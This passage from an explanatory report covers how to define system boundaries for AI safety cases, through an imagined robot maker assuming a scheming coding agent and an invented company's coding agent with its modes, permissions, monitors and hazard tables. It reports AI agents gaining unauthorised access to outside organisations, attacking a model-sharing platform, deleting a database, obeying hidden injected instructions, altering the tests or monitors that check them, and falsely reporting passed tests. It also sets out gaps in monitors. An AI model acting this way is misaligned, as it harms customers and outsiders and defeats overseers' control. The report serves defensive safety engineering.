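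The same model appears on both sides of the first row because RobotCorp assures the configured agent, not the model. A carmaker would normally include a bought steering controller in the item and rely on the supplier's safety manual, but RobotCorp had nothing similar to rely on.

It first tried to use DeepMind's safety case, but this failed for three reasons. The claim covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which a customer buying the model does not get. The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was at least $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. The argument also had unresolved objections.

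RobotCorp therefore made worst-case assumptions about the supplied part. In its safety case, the company assumed that the agent writes code at least as well as its best reviewer, knows the whole codebase and the review process, and may spread an attack over any number of separate changes. The only limit it assumed is that the agent cannot alter the checking environment or the records that trace each change to a requirement. RobotCorp can reasonably leave the base model outside the boundary because the controls do not require the model to be harmless. However, RobotCorp would above all have to prove that the agent cannot alter the environment or the records, since the controls depend on this.

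The definition also changed during the work. RobotCorp had wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, but could not make a convincing case. It limited the agent to product developers, then extended the boundary to include the software development process, organisational learning and the robots' surroundings, where it could add controls. Finally, it changed the decision to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence, and left deployment for a later decision.

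Redrawing a boundary can also hide a problem, so Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a case "becomes coherent only by narrowing the system boundary". RobotCorp's final boundary passes this test fairly well because, although it narrowed who could use the agent, it widened what the analysis covered.

RobotCorp identified a configuration by its model version, scaffold and permissions. If any of the three changes, the agent can only propose code until the company has checked it again. An engineer could apply this rule without judging whether the update is important. But the role-played decision-maker noticed that the agent may become more capable by accumulating context and getting to know the code and its reviewers, which the rule would miss because none of the three would change.

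Writing the scope down also makes it easier to check how a safety case divides up risk. RobotCorp wanted the chance of unacceptable harm from three months' use to be below 1 in 10,000. It gave half of this to human malice and divided the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems, but the draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code and leaves nothing for the direct actions. A reader can find this gap only because the draft names both routes. The study states that these allocations are not yet set.

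RobotCorp is imaginary and its evidence does not exist yet, so the example shows that a customer can write such a definition but not that the controls would work. Barrett and colleagues conclude that model developers should supply component safety cases. These would state the conditions of use and the customer's obligations, as suppliers do under ISO 26262 and EN 50129. They would also include known ways the model fails and test results tied to a particular configuration.

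### Defining a training run

A model can cause harm before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

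According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training and exclude internal and external deployment. They call for some of what a system definition contains. OpenAI suggests attacking every service that the model could touch during training, such as an internet cache, to find weaknesses. Before doing so, a team needs a list of those services, which an engineer would call a list of interfaces. The guidelines also give people a role, since an alert should reach someone on call and automatically pause the run.

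A training run is harder to define than a finished product because the model keeps changing. A description written at the start may be wrong about the model's abilities a month later, even if the computers around it stay the same. OpenAI's requirement applies before *continuing* a run, which suggests repeated checks. A useful definition would therefore have to state how much the model may improve before the next check.

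OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In research, the model runs in isolated environments, and frontier training has no live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. This division makes clear which stage a safety review covers, but a hazard analysis of internal deployment would also need a description of the teams, tools and permissions involved.

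Feakins and colleagues would probably object to separate documents for each stage. Railways do use several nested definitions, but they pass conditions from one to the next. If the argument for training relies on the model having no internet access, the internal deployment team has to know that this protection ends when its stage begins.

### What the documents leave out

The table compares these documents against the fields in the car and railway definitions. "Missing" means the document does not call for the information or, for the two safety cases, does not contain it. The DeepMind column is based on the external review.

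The table has the most gaps in its rows on failures and responsibility. A level crossing has a procedure for a failed radar, but Annex XI does not require developers to describe what users should do if the model becomes unavailable or starts to behave differently. NIST covers switching a system off, but under Manage, after the system has been mapped. CSM-RA requires the organisations on both sides of an interface to agree on who controls a hazard, but no document in the table does.

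| Field | AI Act, Annex XI | Code of Practice model report | NIST Map function | ISO/IEC 42005 | DeepMind's safety case | RobotCorp example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and functions | Partly: general tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: "internal deployment" | Yes |
| Version and parts | Partly: mainly the model | Yes: versions and safeguards | Partly | Partly | Partly: model only | Yes |
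| Boundary | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partly: scope of the assessment | Missing | Yes |
| Interfaces | Partly: means of integration | Partly: tools and other affordances | Partly: third-party parts | Partly | Missing | Partly |
| Operating conditions | Missing | Partly: expected uses | Yes | Yes | Missing | Yes |
| Operation after a failure | Missing | Missing | Missing | Partly: possible failures | Missing | Partly: suspending the agent |
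| People and procedures | Missing | Partly: level of oversight | Yes | Partly: people affected | Partly: "default oversight" | Yes |
| Assumptions | Partly: about the design | Yes: when the justification fails | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Who controls each shared hazard | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| When to revise | Partly: keep up to date | Yes | Missing | Partly | Partly: about four months | Yes: any new configuration |

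## Writing a definition for a general-purpose model deployment

A developer that wants something like an item definition for a general-purpose AI model first has to choose something narrow enough to define. A model that writes code, translates letters and answers questions about medicines has no single purpose, and no team could analyse every product that might contain it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle. It proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, with an operational design domain like those used for automated cars.

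An intended use can still be too vague. "Helps programmers write code" covers both an assistant that only suggests text and one that can change a bank's live systems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for banks and their regulators, therefore describes a single deployment, identified by the model version, the software around the model, the tools, the credentials, the computers it runs on, the accountable owner and the date of the configuration. Under this scheme, an agent that can only read a test system is a different deployment from the same agent with the password to the live system.

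The rest of this section works through an example in which the company, Alder, and all its figures are invented. Alder's coding agent, Alder Code, is a general-purpose model with a shell, web access and a memory.

### Version, functions and modes

Alder's engineers start with the configuration:

- Model: Alder 3, version of 1 September 2026
- Agent software: release 2.6, with system prompt 41 and memory switched on
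- Longest task without a person: eight hours
- Accountable owner: the head of the Alder Code product
- Valid from 1 October to 31 December 2026, unless a listed change ends it sooner

They then list ten functions:

1. Read the customer's code and documents
2. Search the web and read pages
3. Write and edit code
4. Run commands in a shell, through which a user can start almost any program on a computer
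5. Install software packages
6. Run tests and report the results
7. Propose a change for a person to review
8. Save notes to memory and use them in later sessions
9. Ask the user for permission or clarification
10. Stop, and undo its own changes

The last two functions are easy to forget because they produce no code. But an agent that deletes a folder and then asks for permission has failed to perform a function, and the engineers will look for that failure only if the function is on the list.

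Alder Code has five operating modes:

| Mode | What the agent does | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Reads code and proposes text, but runs no commands | The developer, who does the work |
| Approve | Runs each command after the developer approves it | The developer, before each command |
| Unattended | Works alone for up to eight hours | The developer afterwards, or Alder's staff after an alert |
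| Internal use | Works on Alder's own code, including its monitoring software | Alder's engineers |
| Testing | Attempts tasks from Alder or an outside evaluator, with some safeguards off | The test team |

If the monitoring service fails, Approve and Unattended switch to Suggest. This serves the same purpose as the procedure for a broken radar at a level crossing.

The engineers leave out the arrangement in which several copies of the agent work in parallel and share their findings. Some AI companies use this arrangement for research. It would need its own description because the engineers would have to record which copies may give work or credentials to others.

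The names of the modes describe what Alder intends, but users may behave differently. Hsu and colleagues would class Approve mode as human-approved only if there is evidence in the logs that people consider the commands. If developers accept 99 of every 100 commands within two seconds, the agent is effectively working alone, and the engineers should analyse it as such. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal, and occasionally inserting a harmless but wrong proposal to see whether anyone notices.

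### Functions that nobody can list

Function 4 is a problem for the whole list because a shell can start any program. "Run commands" could mean renaming a file or erasing a disk. Users can also ask a general-purpose model for things unrelated to code.

Alder's engineers can deal with much of this by listing kinds of action instead of tasks. Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard it is to reverse the result, and require a deployment to state which it permits and which it prohibits. Alder permits five: reading, analysing, drafting, recommending, and writing to internal records, which includes proposing a code change. It prohibits the other seven:

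- merging code or closing a case
- contacting people outside the company
- limited transactions, such as blocking a payment card
- moving money
- filing documents with a regulator
- changing access rights or infrastructure
- creating other agents

The engineers can now ask what happens if the agent merges code without a review, and they do not need to know which of a thousand commands would do it. They can also enforce the answer by giving the agent credentials that cannot merge code. The tools then have these limits:

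| Tool | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Commands inside the project folder | Administrator commands and live systems |
| Web access | Reading pages and downloading packages from an approved list | Logging in, filling in forms, uploading files |
| Memory | Notes on one project, which Alder deletes after 90 days | Notes from other projects or customers |
| Code repository | Proposing a change | Merging it or altering who has access |

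The classes overlap more than they appear to in the table. To read a web page, the agent has to send a request, and that request can carry information out of the company, so an agent with permission only to read files and web pages can still leak a password. Hsu and colleagues place reading among the classes with nothing to reverse, but they exclude leaks through security weaknesses from their scope. A financial firm may have another team that covers those leaks, but Alder has to cover them itself.

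Car engineers cannot list every driving situation either, and they aim to cover the essential ones, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). This is easier for lane centering because it has one purpose, from which they can judge what is essential. Alder Code's list of actions works well where software enforces it. It does little to prevent harm through words, such as a fake invoice that a user asks the agent to write, because drafting text is permitted whatever the text contains.

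The difficulty with functions also affects the choice of method. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic coding agent that an AI company uses internally. They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent. They used three other methods, including STPA, and examined the commands that people and the agent give each other. In one unsafe case, a safety team's order to stop the agent arrives after the harm has occurred. Alder could reasonably apply HAZOP guide words to the ten functions and STPA to approvals and stop orders.

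Lists from other fields can fill some of the remaining gaps. Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case for the fictional robot maker RobotCorp with British guidance on insider threats, and noticed that they had not considered an agent influencing employees or helping a malicious person reach company data. Neither hazard is specific to a tool, so a team that worked only from the tool list would probably miss both.

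### Users, integrators and open weights

Alder's customers are developers, who use Alder Code directly, and integrators, which are companies that build it into their own products. Alder has contracts with 40 large integrators. Thousands more sign up online, and Alder knows little about what they make.

The car industry's safety element out of context and the railways' application conditions both suggest a solution, which is to state an assumed use and the duties that come with it. Alder sets four conditions:

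1. The integrator gives the agent no credentials that can change a live system.
2. A person who did not request a code change reviews it before merging it.
3. The integrator keeps session logs for 30 days.
4. The integrator repeats its own tests before it moves to a new model version.

The fourth condition also creates a duty for Alder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change without the knowledge of a company that builds on it, so the configuration the company assessed no longer exists. Integrators can therefore meet the condition only if Alder keeps the old version available for a stated time, say 60 days.

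The second condition substitutes for Alder's oversight, which customers do not get with the model. If Alder's test results depended on its engineers reviewing every change, the integrator needs to know that.

Written conditions work best with the 40 large integrators, whose safety staff can accept them by name. Alder has little reason to believe that a student who clicks "I agree" to the same conditions will follow them. For users like this, Alder should rely on limits that its own software enforces.

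Hsu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about banks whose employees build their own agents on a shared platform. They think a single profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be useful, because the agents and tools change all the time. They propose a baseline that states what no agent on the platform can do. Each agent then has its own profile that depends on the baseline, so if any agent breaks through the baseline, every profile becomes invalid. For Alder, the baseline could be that no integrator's agent can merge code or create other agents through Alder's service. This covers unknown integrators well, as long as the limit applies to something that passes through Alder's service. Alder can't control what happens when an integrator connects the agent to its own merging tool.

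Publishing a model's weights removes even that baseline. If Alder published the weights of Alder 3, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone could run the model without the blocked actions, retrain it to refuse less, or connect it to any tool. Alder would have no logs to monitor, no way to withdraw the copies, and no fixed environment to describe. Its conditions of use would restrict only people who chose to follow them.

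Alder could still do a hazard analysis before publication, but it would have to assume no safeguards, capable users, and any tool that exists or might appear while people still use the model. A company that runs the open model knows its own environment and can write an ordinary definition for its deployment. Such a definition helps with careful users but does almost nothing about malicious ones, so Alder has to judge the weights by the worst plausible use.

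### Environment, safeguards and assumptions

Alder's engineers describe the environment as either a developer's computer or a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project on Alder's servers. The agent reads text written by strangers, including web pages and code. Network connections may fail during a task. The engineers also record what they do not know, such as whether a customer has recent backups.

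The existing safeguards are:

- a classifier, which is a smaller model that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks
- the permission prompts in Approve mode
- the limits on the agent's credentials and on the sandbox
- an automatic monitor that reads each session and alerts Alder's staff within 30 minutes of its end
- version control, through which a developer can restore earlier files

The monitor's delay matches the figure that OpenAI has reported for its internal coding agents, according to Carlucci and colleagues, but it starts only when the session ends. In Unattended mode, a harmful command in the first minute of an eight-hour task could go unnoticed for almost eight and a half hours. The engineers should therefore not count the monitor as protection against harm that happens quickly, such as the deletion of a database.

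For assumptions, Alder also adopts Hsu and colleagues' idea of labeling each statement by its source. The label shows whether someone measured the statement, derived it from the deployed settings, copied it from a document or attested to it, or whether it has no source.

| Assumption | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines have no internet connection | The outside evaluator's written confirmation | Document |
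| Developers read commands before they approve them | Approval times, and a trial with deliberately wrong commands | Measurement |
| The agent cannot merge code | The permissions on its credentials | Settings |
| Customers can restore deleted files | The customer's statement | Attestation |
| The monitor recognises misbehaviour by this model version | Tests with the previous version | None for this version |

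Events at Anthropic show that the evidence in the first row is too weak. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during evaluations, because neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew that the test machines could reach the internet. The incidents dated back to April and Anthropic found them in July, so a connection test before each run would have been more useful than a written assurance.

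Alder's engineers add such a test and change the source to "measurement". The last row needs work too. Carlucci and colleagues call the problem a sudden gap, since a new model can behave differently overnight while the safeguards still suit the old one. Alder should leave the monitor out of its argument for the new version until it has repeated the monitor tests.

### Misuse, incidents and changes that end the definition

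The engineers list four kinds of foreseeable misuse:

- A developer gives the agent an administrator's password to save time.
- A user asks for help with an attack and describes it as a security exercise.
- A stranger hides instructions for the agent in public code or on a web page.
- A customer uses the agent for software in a field that Alder has not tested.

Khlaaf's categories help with the last kind. They are the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which something can enter or leave the system, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's assets. Khlaaf asks assessors to consider every category, even one that seems to pose no risk. For example, protected characteristics matter for a coding agent if a customer asks it to write a program that ranks job applicants, because the code might run perfectly and still reject older applicants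 more often.

The entry on known incidents describes a trial in which Alder's agent deleted a customer's test database because two folders had similar names. As ISO 26262 suggests for cars, the engineers also include incidents with similar systems, such as the evaluation incidents at Anthropic and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

The final field lists the changes that end the definition's validity:

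- a new version of the model, the system prompt or the agent software
- a new tool, or permission for one of the seven prohibited kinds of action
- the removal or weakening of a safeguard
- a new field of use or a new accountable owner
- evidence that the model can do something Alder assumed it could not

Hsu and colleagues distinguish between changes that void a profile and changes that require repeating only some tests. Alder could treat a spelling correction in the system prompt as the second kind, if somebody records why.

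A list like this covers single decisions, but protection can also weaken gradually. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might grant a few more exceptions to its permission rules each month, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent proposes more code. Each step is reasonable, and none would end the definition by itself. Alder can set limits in advance, for example that the definition lapses if there are more than 20 permission exceptions or if a reviewer has more than 30 changes to review a day. The numbers are partly arbitrary, but exceeding one gives someone a reason to check whether protection has weakened.

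The last entry in the list concerns a more basic objection from Lee and colleagues, who argue that traditional safety cases rely on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Users discover some abilities after release by trying prompts or tools that the developer did not. The entries about configuration and use would miss these abilities because nothing they list has changed, and the last entry takes effect only once somebody has noticed the new ability.

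Alder's software could detect use outside the definition by counting attempts at prohibited actions, requests unrelated to code, and tasks in fields that the definition excludes. A rise in any of these would show that the definition no longer describes what people do. But people can check only a few of the cases. If a million sessions take place each week and the software flags one in a thousand, staff would have 1,000 to review. Anthropic's published account of its internal monitoring gives a throughput of roughly 30 summaries a week, according to Carlucci and colleagues. At that rate, Alder's staff would read about 3% of the flagged sessions.

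Monitoring is therefore good at finding common changes in use, but it often misses a rare, dangerous one until after the damage is done, and it cannot reverse that damage. Where an action could cause irreversible harm, Alder would do better to assume that the model is more capable than its tests have shown and block the action.

### Three boundaries

Alder's engineers could draw the boundary around the weights alone, around the whole product with its safeguards, or around the product and the company that runs it. The third choice includes the staff who update the model, respond to alerts and set up tests. Customers are outside the boundary in all three cases, which is why the conditions of use matter.

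| Hazard | Weights alone | Product and safeguards | Product and company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a person instructions for a crime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes code with a security flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes or changes the wrong files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sends a customer's secrets to an outsider | No | Yes | Yes |
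| Enters a computer system without its owner's permission | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carries an error in its memory into later sessions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has safeguards that suit an older model version | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps running because a stop order comes too late | No | No | Yes |
| Works in a test environment that is connected to real systems | No | No | Yes |
| Alters the tests or monitoring software that check it | No | No | Yes |

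If the boundary is drawn around the weights, only text crosses it. The engineers would find two hazards, both about what the text contains. They might note that the model tends to obey hidden instructions, but that tendency is harmful only when the agent can act on them.

The product boundary adds five hazards and suits most of what customers see, but it can be misleading about testing. Anthropic ran its evaluations without the classifiers and monitoring used with its released models, and it believes these safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. An engineer who analysed only the released product could have correctly rated unauthorised access as well controlled in that product, but the rating would not have applied to the evaluations.

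The four hazards in the last rows come from company decisions. They resemble several of the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues found when they drew the system boundary around a whole AI developer, such as safeguards that do not match the model and an agent that works faster than people can detect and stop it. This boundary is important for internal use because Alder Code can edit the software that monitors it.

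A wide boundary can still omit people. Carlucci and colleagues started from six losses that a developer's stakeholders would find unacceptable, including loss of intellectual property, reputation, revenue and control over the company's code. Harm to an outside organisation would appear in their analysis mainly as damage to the developer's reputation or legal position. They chose this scope to keep the analysis manageable, and noted that society has its own losses. If Alder wants its analysis to cover outsiders, it has to list harm to them separately, as ISO 26262 does by defining harm as injury to any person.

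Carlucci and colleagues also accept that other analysts, working from the same sources, would plausibly draw different boundaries and find different hazards. A developer such as Alder could take advantage of this by drawing the boundary around the weights, reporting two hazards, and truthfully stating that it had analysed everything inside.

The best protection is a list of exclusions, each with a reason and the name of whoever analyses the hazard instead:

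| Excluded | Reason | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | Alder does not offer this | Nobody, and the software blocks it |
| Faulty code that a customer merges | The customer controls its own review process | The integrator, under condition 2 |
| Theft of the model weights | A separate security assessment exists | Alder's security team |
| Harm through text unrelated to code | Alder sells the product for coding | Nobody |

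The last row is useful because it would be embarrassing to publish. A reviewer can see that the stated reason describes what Alder sells and does not change what users will ask for. Alder would have to include the hazard in the analysis or admit that it has accepted the risk.

Alder could still write a plausible reason in every row, and if nobody outside the company can reject a reason, the list only makes the omission easier to find later. CSM-RA gives an independent body that role for railway changes. Carlucci and colleagues found a related gap in the material AI developers publish, which names someone who can expand a deployment early but no one with matching authority to reduce it. Alder should name both people in its definition.

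### Counting the rows

An engineer who adapts the guide words from the car studies might use eight for Alder Code: not done, too much, too little, wrong target, not requested, too early or too late, does not stop, and wrongly reported. The last one covers an agent that reports that its tests passed when it never ran them. Ten functions and eight guide words give 80 possible malfunctions.

The situations combine three variables:

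- the five operating modes
- what the agent can reach: only a sandbox, the open web, or live systems
- whether the agent reads only trusted text or also text by strangers

This gives 30 combinations. The engineers remove two because the agent cannot act on live systems in Suggest mode, and four because they assume test machines cannot reach anything outside the sandbox. With 24 situations left, the analysis has 10 × 8 × 24 = 1,920 rows. At five minutes a row, one person would need 160 hours.

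The assumption about test machines would remove 320 of those rows. These rows describe an agent in a test that can reach real systems, so an engineer who relied on the assumption would delete the most relevant part of the table before anyone read it. It would be safer to keep those situations and give the connection test as the reason for a low exposure class.

If Alder adds a tool for sending email, the count rises to 11 functions and 88 malfunctions. The tool also adds a fourth value, other people's inboxes, to what the agent can reach. That value is possible in three of the modes and adds six situations.

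| | Before | With email |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 10 | 11 |
| Malfunctions | 80 | 88 |
| Situations | 24 | 30 |
| Rows | 1,920 | 2,640 |
| Pairs of functions | 45 | 55 |

Adding one tool has increased the rows by 720, or 37.5%. Of these, 192 cover email in the old situations, and the other 528 cover every function in the new ones. Pairs of functions matter as well, since an agent that can both read a confidential file and send an email can send out the file's contents, which neither function allows alone. A team that analysed only the new tool would miss that combination.

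The engineers do not have to rate every row. NHTSA's analysts grouped the lane centering malfunctions under five hazards and rated only those, which meant 240 combinations across 48 situations instead of 7,344. If Alder's engineers check the 80 malfunctions once and then rate the eleven hazards from the boundary table in 24 situations, they have 344 entries. Email would add a twelfth hazard, a message in the customer's name that the customer did not want, and bring the total to 448.

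Grouping can lead an engineer to check a malfunction only once and picture the wrong mode, and a malfunction that is harmless in Suggest mode may be serious in Unattended mode. The engineers should therefore check each malfunction in the least supervised mode where it can occur.

Even 344 entries are a lot to repeat if Alder releases a new model version every month. The engineers can reduce the work by recording what each rating depends on. If the agent's credentials prevent it from merging code, a new model does not change the rating unless it can obtain other credentials. If the rating depends on the model refusing a request or the monitor recognising bad behaviour, the engineers have to test again.
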